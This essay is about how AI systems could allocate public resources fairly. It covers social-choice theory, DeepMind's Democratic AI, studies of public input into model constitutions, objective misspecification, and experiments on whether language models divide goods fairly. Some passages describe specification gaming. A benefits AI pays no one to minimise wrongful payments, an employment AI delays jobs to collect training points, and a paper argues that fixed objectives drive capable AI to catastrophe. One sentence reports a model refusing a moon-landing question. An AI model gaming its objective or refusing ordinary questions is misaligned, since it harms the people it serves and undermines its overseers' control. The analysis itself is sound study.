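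Measures of welfare that allow comparisons between people relax the independence condition. A formula such as the sum still compares two policies using only people's situations under those two, but it takes into account how much each person gains or loses as well as which policy they prefer. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that numbers alone are not enough. If each person's welfare has its own private scale, Arrow's result still holds. If everyone is on the same scale, the three voters might look like this:

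| | Schools | Clinics | Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Cara | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The cycle is gone, but the sum ranks schools first and maximin ranks pensions first, so somebody still has to choose between the formulas. The AI also needs a way to get the numbers. If it asks people and adds up their answers, Ben has an obvious reason to exaggerate and say that clinics are worth 100 to him.

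### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

John Harsanyi thought that a few mild assumptions were enough to settle the choice of formula. Unlike Harsanyi's argument from equal chances, the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) needs no imagined choice of a society. It assumes that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that society ranks prospects by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. It follows that society's score must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant that affects no decision:

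W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

If society also prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, all the weights are positive, but the theorem doesn't determine their size. Setting them equal requires comparing different people's utilities on a common scale, and the same comparisons make it possible to avoid Arrow's result.

The main dispute is over whether the sum has anything to do with utilitarianism. Suppose Ana is indifferent between an income of €20,000 for certain and a coin toss between €10,000 and €40,000. Her utility function must then rise by the same amount from €10,000 to €20,000 as from €20,000 to €40,000. Harsanyi took equal rises in utility to be equal gains in welfare. Sen objected that they only describe which gambles Ana would accept. The first rise in income might do her twice as much good as the second, and she might be indifferent because she enjoys taking risks.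 John Weymark developed this objection in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen Debate on Utilitarianism* (1991). It seems to me that the theorem alone can't justify having an AI maximise total welfare, because none of its assumptions are about welfare.

In 1967 Peter Diamond challenged a different assumption, that a society should rank prospects by expected utility. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and two patients, Ana and Ben, who would benefit equally. Giving the dose to either patient scores 1, and so does tossing a coin, since each then expects half the benefit. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. A society that agrees with them isn't ranking prospects by expected utility, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to it. An AI that maximised the weighted sum would have no reason to toss the coin.

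### An AI that maximises votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI to design a scheme for sharing money that people would vote for. They were trying to avoid choosing a welfare formula, whereas the AI Economist's researchers had picked the planner's objective themselves.

The test was an investment game for four players. At the start of each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a sharing scheme determines how much of it each player receives. If the scheme divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player does best by contributing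 nothing. But if everybody contributes everything, the group ends up with 60% more than it started with.

The AI's scheme had three rivals:

- The strict egalitarian scheme gives everyone an equal share of the fund.
- The libertarian scheme gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution.
- The liberal egalitarian scheme pays players according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed, so a poor player who gives everything gets as much as a rich player who gives everything.

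Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and the players finish the round with these amounts, including the coins they kept:

| Scheme | Richest player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The richest player would have finished with 12.4 coins under the strict egalitarian scheme and 10 under the liberal egalitarian one by contributing nothing, so both schemes give that player a reason to contribute less. In a preliminary experiment, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian scheme and rose under the libertarian one. The poorer players soon learned to contribute more under the liberal egalitarian scheme, but the richest player didn't.

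Training the AI on live players would have taken too long. Koster and colleagues therefore used records of earlier games to train neural networks that imitated how people played. These virtual players also voted. The chance that one of them preferred scheme A to scheme B was

1/(1 + e^(−1.4d)),

where d is the player's total payout under A minus that under B, divided by the number of coins the player receives each round. A player who receives 2 coins a round and earns 2 more in total under A votes for it with a probability of about 80%. A player who receives 10 coins a round would have to earn 10 more. The researchers took this pattern from real votes, but it means that the AI's objective contained a weighting after all, in which a coin counted five times as much when it went to the poorer of these two players.

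The AI then adjusted its scheme over many simulated games to win as many votes as possible against the strongest rival. This was the liberal egalitarian scheme, which had come out ahead in a tournament among the virtual players. The tournament had produced no cycles like the one among Ana, Ben and Cara. New human players tried the AI's scheme and one rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to play again for money. The AI's scheme won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one.

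Like the liberal egalitarian scheme, the AI's scheme rewarded players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. This punished free riders, including rich ones, and gave the richest player a stronger reason to contribute. The researchers gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds, so they could draw its whole scheme as a simple chart of contributions and payouts. This is an advantage over the AI Economist's tax schedules, which its designers could not explain intuitively.

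Koster and colleagues also paid 61 experienced players £2 per vote to do the AI's job in groups where the richest player received 10 coins and the others 4. The AI's scheme won 63.3% of the players' votes. The human referees were more reluctant to give the richest player a low payout, and rewarded poorer players too little for large contributions. But they had practised on only a few simulated games, so the comparison shows more about the value of practice than about human judgement in general.

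The AI's lead over the liberal egalitarian scheme depended on how equal the players' starting wealth was. The AI won 64.5% of the votes when all players started equal. In the two most unequal conditions, where the poorer players received 2 or 4 coins, it won 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie. In the most unequal condition alone, it won 43.5%, although the simulation with virtual players had predicted 51.3%. An AI that relied on simulated citizens to govern would therefore have wrongly predicted a narrow majority for its scheme in that condition.

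### Why the planner needed data on real people

If people simply maximised their own earnings, the AI would not need human data. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second planner on simulated players who adjusted their contributions each round to increase their own returns. These "rational" players voted by the same formula as the virtual humans.

When starting wealth was unequal, this planner gave most of the fund to the three poorer players and neglected the richest. This makes sense as an electoral strategy, because the poorer players have three of the four votes and each coin wins more support from them. The planner trained on imitated humans had the same incentive, but its virtual players withdrew their contributions as real people do, so neglecting the richest player also lost it votes among the poor. The rational players used to train the first planner presumably did not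 withdraw in the same way, so it never learned to account for this.

With real players, the richest one quickly stopped contributing. That player often supplied more of the fund than anyone else could, so the group earned less overall and even the poorer players suffered. People preferred the planner trained on human data by 57.2% to 42.8%. When all players started with the same amount, the two planners' schemes were almost identical and neither was reliably preferred.

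This is good evidence that a planner needs to know how people react to being treated badly, but weaker evidence that votes measure fairness. In a questionnaire after the vote, the best predictor of a player's choice was which scheme they thought would make them personally better off. The researchers also chose the game and the rival schemes. The players knew that their starting wealth was random, whereas voters in a real country disagree about whether the rich earned their money. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and propose their method as a way to find policies for elected representatives to consider.

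### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the condition of not knowing one's place in society, was meant to stop voters from favouring their own interests. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested whether not knowing their place changes what people want from an AI. They recruited 2,508 participants for five online studies and analysed data from 2,101 of them.

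Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The group's fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could help. The participant alone chose whether the AI would follow a principle of helping the most disadvantaged players or one of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping players with dense fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others learned this only afterwards. The other three players were bots, although participants in most of the studies believed they were human.

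Harsanyi, arguing from equal chances, predicted that people behind the veil would choose to collect as many trees as possible. Rawls predicted that they would choose to help the worst off, and most participants behind the veil did. In the second study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil as among people who knew their field. An increase of that size would raise a share of 50% to about 72%.

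People who chose behind the veil to help the worst off also tended to keep that choice. Weidinger and colleagues later assigned participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some of those who had chosen to help the worst off now had a dense field, so they would earn more by switching. In the second study, 66% of these people stuck with their principle if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had known their field. Among people who had chosen behind the veil to maximise the total, only 29% stuck with that principle when it began to disadvantage them.

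Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect to thinking about fairness. In the first study, by one statistical measure, participants' mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst off will naturally mention fairness, whatever led them to that choice. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the role of fairness.

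The veil's effect also depended on how the principles were described. In the fifth study, participants saw only the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and charts of the results, and the veil had no reliable effect on what they chose. Whoever writes the question for a real public could therefore influence the answer, even if nobody knew their own position. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, whereas in earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, people often favoured a compromise that guaranteed everyone a minimum and otherwise maximised the total.

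Apart from the veil, the experiment differs from a vote because one person decided for everyone. In the Democratic AI game, four people with known and conflicting interests each voted, and the votes had to be combined. If people behind the veil disagreed, as they did in these studies, a government would again need a rule for combining their views. Real citizens also can't forget what they earn. Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus that experiments like theirs can't by themselves determine the principles for AI, and that doing so requires democratically legitimate methods.

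### Public input into the rules of real models

Two AI companies have asked members of the public how their language models, which a ministry might rent, should behave.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers. The researchers asked 1,002 US adults to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals, and the participants cast 38,252 votes. The sample matched the population by age, sex, income and region, but excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

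To choose among the proposals, the researchers used software to group participants who voted alike, which produced two groups. They then scored each proposal by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants. If 90% of that group and 50% of the smaller group support a proposal, it has 82% support overall and scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A proposal with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49, so it ranks higher despite having less support overall. This method protects a minority, provided that the software identifies it as a group.

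About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. Both models were closest to liberal opinion, and they did not differ measurably in which political groups they reflected best.

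The public therefore had some influence on the model, but the researchers made many of the decisions about how to turn its proposals into a constitution. They removed proposals they considered irrelevant or unworkable, merged similar ones, and reworded the rest as instructions. They also set the cut-off so that the new constitution contained as many ideas as Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues disclosed these choices and published the data. Anthropic decided what to do with the result. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution it actually used.

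OpenAI used a different method in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how far people agree with the Model Spec, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Disagreements were most common over political, sexual and graphic content, and over criticism of conspiracy theories.

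Researchers and an AI system turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It was cautious partly because participants had judged single answers without considering wider risks, such as mass political persuasion. That is sensible, but OpenAI never asked participants whether these risks changed their minds, and never showed them the final proposals for approval.

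Later work has gathered more detailed opinions without changing who decides. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) is a dataset that pairs people's ratings with written criteria, so that researchers can see why a crowd preferred an answer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of leading models do. With preferences this varied, a single set of rules will disappoint many people, however carefully a company averages their views.

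In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes the company's own intentions for the model. According to Enterprise AI World, the company sought feedback on it from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, and the most common fear was job loss, shared by 64%. A survey of that size is a good way to learn what people worry about, but it gives them no power over the constitution. OpenAI published a new Model Spec in the autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026) judged it similar in philosophy and practice to the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

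Critics want to take the choice of objective away from AI companies. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a few executives and officials make high-stakes choices about AI without political accountability. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Frazier (2026) points out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that in the United States, a law dictating the contents of a model's constitution could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A government that commissioned an AI for its own use would be in a stronger position because it could write the rules into the contract.

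### Whether a vote makes the result fair

Suppose the people affected do make the final decision. Ana, Ben and Cara have 30 coins each, and an AI carries out whatever the majority wants. Ana and Ben vote to divide Cara's coins between them, which leaves 45, 45 and 0. Everyone had one vote and the AI counted correctly, but few people would call the result fair. The total hasn't changed, and the Gini coefficient has risen from 0 to 0.33.

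One defence of majority rule is that Cara can try to split the majority against her. She could offer Ben 60 coins to join her in taking everything from Ana, which would leave Cara with her original 30. The cycles that make majority rule unstable would then also keep any one person from losing for ever. This works only if the majority can split, and Ben may never accept her offer if he and Ana share a religion or a language that Cara doesn't.

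A lottery would give Cara some power in every case. Caiata and colleagues define a fair procedure as one in which each of N people controls an equal 1/N share of the decision and uses it for their favourite option. If two people want option A and one wants option B, the AI should choose A with a probability of two thirds and B with one third. They score a procedure by the fraction of these shares it puts into effect. A coin toss between A and B scores 5/6. Majority rule, under which A always wins, scores only 2/3 because the third person's share never counts. Koster and colleagues used such a lottery in their game, so a scheme with three of the four votes had a 75% chance of being played again. The lottery also removed any reason to vote tactically.

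But an equal share of the decision doesn't ensure a fair result either. If three people each most want all 90 coins for themselves, the lottery gives each an expected 30 but always leaves two with nothing. The lottery is much better suited to repeated choices with tolerable results, such as which child sits in the front of the car, than to decisions about who can afford to eat.

The scoring method from the Anthropic experiment would block Ana and Ben's proposal. If they form one group and Cara another, the proposal scores 1 × 0 = 0. But the same method would give a rich minority a veto over taxes. In the society where three people would earn 0, 72 and 360, a tax that both poorer people support also scores 0 if the richest person counts as a group and objects.

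Koster and colleagues suggest combining the votes with constraints that protect particular groups. For instance, the AI could reject any policy that leaves someone with fewer than 20 coins. That would save Cara from losing everything, though Ana and Ben could still take 10 of her coins. Somebody would also have to set the limit and stop the majority from lowering it.

A method that only counts votes can't distinguish robbery from redistribution, because in both cases a majority takes money from a minority. Cara began with the same amount as everybody else, whereas the richest player in the Democratic AI game, through luck alone, began with up to five times as much as the others. To treat those two cases differently, an AI would need a standard of fair shares that doesn't come from the vote.

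## How the objective given to the AI can miss what was meant

Even people who agree on what is fair have to state it in a form that a computer can use. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective so that pursuing it produces what was meant. An objective can leave out something that people value. It can also measure something they value with a poor proxy, as the South African system did when it treated a bank deposit as income. And a measure can work well until people learn about it and change their behaviour to meet it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. These problems need different fixes, because adding a forgotten value doesn't improve a bad proxy, and people can still game a good one.

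### An agency that counts only wrongful payments

Suppose a benefits agency tells an AI to minimise payments to people who aren't eligible. The AI does best by paying no one. The ministry wanted the agency to pay everyone who is eligible and nobody else, but the objective doesn't penalise the AI for leaving eligible people unpaid.

To include the other half, the ministry has to put a cost on wrongful refusals. Let a wrongful payment cost c and a wrongful refusal cost d, and let p be the probability that an applicant is eligible. Paying then has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and refusing has an expected cost of pd. The agency should pay when

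p > c/(c + d).

If the two errors are equally bad, the agency should pay anyone who is more likely than not to be eligible. If a wrongful payment is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold rises to 90%. The original objective in effect gave wrongful refusals no weight, which puts the threshold at 100%, a level no applicant can exceed.

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants. The AI gives 400 of them a 95% chance of being eligible, 300 an 80% chance, 200 a 60% chance and 100 a 30% chance. If these estimates are accurate, 770 of the applicants are eligible.

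| Weighting of the errors | Threshold | People paid | Wrongful payments | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrongful payments count | 100% | 0 | 0 | 770 |
| A wrongful payment counts nine times as much | 90% | 400 | 20 | 390 |
| Both count the same | 50% | 900 | 160 | 30 |
| A wrongful refusal counts nine times as much | 10% | 1,000 | 230 | 0 |

The AI's estimates are the same in every row, so better predictions wouldn't settle which row to choose. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% prevents 140 wrongful payments and causes 360 more wrongful refusals. If the grant is €100 and there are a million taxpayers, the 140 payments cost each taxpayer about one cent, while each of the 360 people wrongly refused loses €100. Choosing the weight therefore means choosing how much of the loss falls on taxpayers and how much on people wrongly refused.

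A ministry could still defend a high weight on wrongful payments. Publicity about fraud might reduce support for the whole programme, and people paid by mistake may have to repay money they have already spent. But a ministry that never chose a weight hasn't made that argument, and its accounts may even record a wrongful refusal as a saving.

Human administrators face a milder version of the same incentive. The US government has long imposed financial penalties on states whose payment error rate for food assistance is too high. That rate includes overpayments and underpayments, but wrongful denials count toward a separate measure that carries no such penalty. If a state gave an AI the goal of avoiding penalties, the AI would have a reason to deny doubtful cases.

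The threshold also depends on accurate probabilities. An AI may estimate them better for some groups than for others, which raises separate questions about error rates.

### What happens to the values left out

The agency's omission is easy to spot because only two kinds of error matter, but a government cares about many more things than it can list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an AI optimises only some of what the government cares about.

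In this model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the features. The robot then changes the world until the objective is as high as possible, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature left out of the robot's objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If such a feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective, so the state would not be final.

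An objective that misses what was meant can look successful at first. Suppose an agency has 100 hours of staff time a day and divides them between checking claims and helping applicants. With x hours of checks, the value of its work is √x + √(100 − x), so each extra hour of either activity adds less than the one before. The agency starts with 10 hours of checks, which gives a value of 12.6, and tells an AI to increase checks. The value rises to 14.1 at 50 hours, so the results of a pilot project that ended there would support using the objective across the whole country. With more checks, the value falls back to 12.6 at 90 hours and to 10 at 100 hours, when nobody helps applicants.

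The loss in this example stops at 10 because the agency can't spend less than zero hours on help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit under two conditions. The first is, loosely, that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each feature brings diminishing benefits or rising costs. The second is that some unmentioned feature can fall far enough. When both hold, the person's welfare ends up below any given level, whichever features the objective includes and however the robot pursues it. The agency might meet the second condition if its AI could shift work onto applicants by demanding ever more documents and journeys. Real harms usually have some limit, so for a government the theorem is best read as a warning that an omitted value can fall all the way to that limit.

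One remedy in the model is for the robot to leave every unmentioned feature unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. But it is hard to build a robot that protects a long list of things nobody has written down.

The other remedy is for the person to review the state of the world at regular intervals, with the option to give the robot a new objective or switch it off. Reviews alone aren't enough, because a wasteful robot could destroy a lot of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain elsewhere. In that worst case, the person does best to switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot reduces unmentioned features only where this helps its objective. If the objective names the features that currently matter most at the margin, and the robot changes the world slowly enough between reviews, each step makes the person better off. Combining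 both remedies, so that the robot can change only the features that are most and least valuable at the margin, leads to the best possible state.

At the start of the example, an extra hour of checks is worth three times as much as an extra hour of help, so "more checks" is the right instruction. If the AI moves 10 hours a month from help to checks and the agency reviews it monthly, the agency can stop it after four months, when the value is highest. If the AI moves all 90 hours before the first review, the value has already dropped to 10 by then.

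Governments often can't meet these conditions. The person in the model observes every feature and knows its worth, whereas the agency that ran the South African grant couldn't tell from its totals why millions of people had stopped applying. Corrections can also be slow. Several of the grant's rules were in force for nearly three years before the High Court ruled against them. A delay that long is more dangerous with a faster AI.

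*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. Under the paper's conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe. Catastrophe here means a result below a safety threshold that even an AI with no information about the world or people's wishes could meet. Such an AI is fairly harmless because it takes competence to do great damage. A safe objective would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

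Much of this depends on the premise that competently pursuing an arbitrary objective would ruin almost everything people value. That is plausible for a superintelligence that can rearrange the world, but not for software that can only approve or refuse grants. The theorem also concerns objectives that never change, so it is a reason to keep the power to revise them.

### Health spending as a proxy for need

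An objective can specify the right value and still measure it badly. In the best-known case, American hospitals used commercial software to select patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted each patient's future healthcare costs and treated high costs as a sign of high need.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the software's scores with patients' actual health. They used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each patient, they had the score, costs, number of active chronic conditions and measurements such as blood pressure.

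The software didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the score above which the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Because of unequal access to care, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

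More data or a more powerful model would not have solved this problem, because even a perfect forecast of spending would have ranked a patient who couldn't get appointments below an equally sick patient who could. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to make the software predict a combination of costs and health rather than costs alone. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the change reduced that gap by 84%. The new target is also a proxy, because the records only include conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, but it is closer to need.

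The hospital's programme might also have existed mainly to save money. In that case, predicted cost would have been a more sensible target, and critics would have had to dispute the aim itself.

The study is now a standard example, although *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that it covers one algorithm at one medical centre. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) has developers ask whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reported that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use lead to biased results. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) explains why ordinary testing can miss the problem. Cost is reliable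 and easy to measure, so a conventional evaluation would have approved it as a target. Detecting the problem requires asking whether cost means the same thing for people with unequal access to care, preferably before training the model.

A proxy can also fail by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. Suppose an employment agency gives its AI 10 points for each person who finds a job and 1 point for each month someone spends on a training course, since courses help people find jobs. Keeping a person on courses for two years scores 24 points, so the AI can score more by delaying the job. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result in a simple model. Even a small reward for the means can make it optimal to keep collecting that reward forever, if the alternative is a large reward followed by a long wait for the next one.

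### When people respond to the measure

Cost was a poor proxy for need even when patients did nothing to influence it, but other measures become poor proxies because people respond to them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the problem is also familiar in welfare programmes.

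Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover documented the manipulation of a poverty score in Colombia in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011). The government calculated the score from household surveys, and families below a threshold qualified for social programmes. After local officials obtained the formula, the number of households just below the threshold jumped, with far fewer just above it. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that the manipulation came at least partly from politicians trying to win votes, not just from poor families trying to get help.

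Gaming also changes who benefits. If the budget is fixed, each household that an official moves below the threshold leaves less money for others, and people who don't know such an official are the most likely to lose out.

A government could keep its formula secret, but applicants would then find it harder to challenge a decision. It could also rely on facts that are hard to fake, or audit a random sample of cases. Having the AI update the formula regularly might make gaming harder, but honest applicants would be less able to tell whether they qualify. Some researchers use the name Goodhart's law for almost any failure of a proxy. It is more useful here to reserve the name for proxies that fail because people respond to them, since testing on old records can identify a proxy that was always poor but can't predict how people will respond next year.

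### Telling a language model to be fair

Any formula may leave something out, so a ministry might prefer to tell a language model in ordinary words to be fair. Researchers have tested how models respond to such an instruction.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models problems that human participants had solved in an earlier study by Herreiner and Puppe. In one, three people share three items and 5 units of money. They value the items as follows:

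| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cara | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ana gets item 1, Ben gets item 2 and the money, and Cara gets item 3, each has 45, for a total of 135. The largest possible total is 140, but it requires giving items 1 and 3 to Cara, which leaves Ana with nothing except perhaps the money. When asked for the fairest division, 55.1% of the human participants chose the equal one. GPT-4o chose it in 8% of its 100 attempts and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

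Across all ten problems, the models often found envy-free divisions, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. Such a division can still be very unequal if one person values their share much more than another values theirs. Hosseini and Khanna also told the models that they cared about a particular kind of fairness. When that was minimising inequality, GPT-4o succeeded in only about 17% of its answers, and the other models did worse.

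*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on larger problems, typically with 15 items and five people. The researchers scored each division for total welfare and for a relaxed version of freedom from envy, which lets each person ignore one item in anyone else's share. If Ana values her own share at 20 and Ben's share without its best item at 50, that comparison scores 40%. The division's overall score is that of its lowest comparison.

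When asked only to be fair, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini reached between 92% and 94% of the highest possible total welfare, but averaged 35%, 36% and 17% respectively on envy, where a higher score is fairer. An ordinary algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's welfare scored 100% on envy and still reached 86% of the highest total, so the models gave up a lot of fairness for a slightly larger total.

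Favouring the total is particularly unfair when people value things on different scales. In these problems, some people placed higher values on everything, and the models scored worse on envy as those differences grew. If a ministry's model behaved this way, asking applicants to rate their own needs would reward exaggeration. The models did better on 4,835 real problems from the website Spliddit, where each person divides 1,000 points among the items.

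Cookson and colleagues also compared ways of giving the instruction. When they defined the envy standard and called it fairness, scores were higher but still fell as people's scales diverged. They then presented the same standard as a purely mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or sharing goods. This time GPT-4o and Gemini kept their envy scores steady, but Claude still favoured the total. Stating a formula was the best way to steer these models, but it didn't work reliably for all three.

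### Why other experiments find a strong dislike of inequality

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that most of the models they tested prefer equal shares. They had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other cannot punish a low offer. Most of the models offered close to half in at least some versions of the game, but Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing every time.

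Cook and colleagues estimated how much each model's choices penalised inequality. If a player offers a share p of less than half, the value of the outcome to that player is

(1 − p) − α(1 − 2p),

where 1 − 2p is the player's lead over the other. If α is above 0.5, the best offer is an even split, and if it is below 0.5, the best offer is nothing. Converted from the logarithms in the paper, the estimate was about 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2, against about 0.4 for people in earlier experiments. (Many people do share, because individuals differ widely around that average.)

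The models' aversion to inequality was strong but easy to shift. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 51% of the money when it played the role of the player who divides it, but recommended offering only about 6% when it advised that player. Presenting the decision as a currency exchange also led models to keep more. An official who asks a model for advice could therefore get a very different answer than if the model made the decision itself.

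An equal offer may not reflect a concern for equality. One Phi 4 model justified an offer of 40% partly by noting that people commonly accept such offers, which is irrelevant in a game where rejection costs the first player nothing. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) studied the ultimatum game, where rejection leaves both players with nothing. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for a small Llama model. A larger Llama model offered about 92% of $10 when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a human. In a revised abstract, they attribute the most generous offers to the risk of rejection.

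These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Cookson and colleagues. Every way of dividing €100 has the same total, so an even split of money doesn't reduce total welfare. In the problem with Ana, Ben and Cara, choosing equality lowers the total by 5 units. A model that maximized the total and used equality only to break ties would therefore appear strongly egalitarian in the dictator game and indifferent to inequality when dividing items. The experiments used different models, so they can't confirm that any one model follows this rule.

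The tasks also differ in difficulty. The dictator game requires a single number, whereas there are over 30 billion ways to divide 15 items among five people. Cookson and colleagues told the models to answer without showing their reasoning. One quick method is to give each item to whoever values it most, which produces the highest total value. Hosseini and Khanna found similar shortcuts in the models' explanations. When the researchers instead offered a menu of finished divisions, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never chose it, so difficulty can't fully explain the models' choices.

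### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in the item-sharing experiments date from 2024. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested several later models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, on questions that 150 people had already answered. In each question, four pirates divide ten items, and the model plays one of the pirates and judges its own share. In one case, the pirate receives a trophy and a jacket worth 73 to them, more than a quarter of the total of 236.

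The newer models were stricter than people. When the question was whether their share was acceptable, people accepted 73% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 30%. Although GPT-5.6-Terra is more capable than Phi-4, a much smaller and older model, its answers matched individual participants' answers less often, 61% of the time compared with 67%.

The question also influenced which standard the models applied. Han and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of three of them. If the question gave only the model's own share, the model usually checked whether it had at least a quarter of the total value. If the question gave every share and offered the option of swapping, the model mostly considered its own gain, unless the division was already free of envy. A ministry could therefore unintentionally change the standard of fairness its AI applies by rewording a form.

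A strict standard can also prevent agreement. If two heirs both want a house that can't be split or sold, no division is free of envy. A model that negotiates for one of them and insists on an envy-free division would block compromises that both heirs might accept. But Han and colleagues tested only GPT-5.6-Terra's judgements about its own share, so their results don't show how it would divide items among others.

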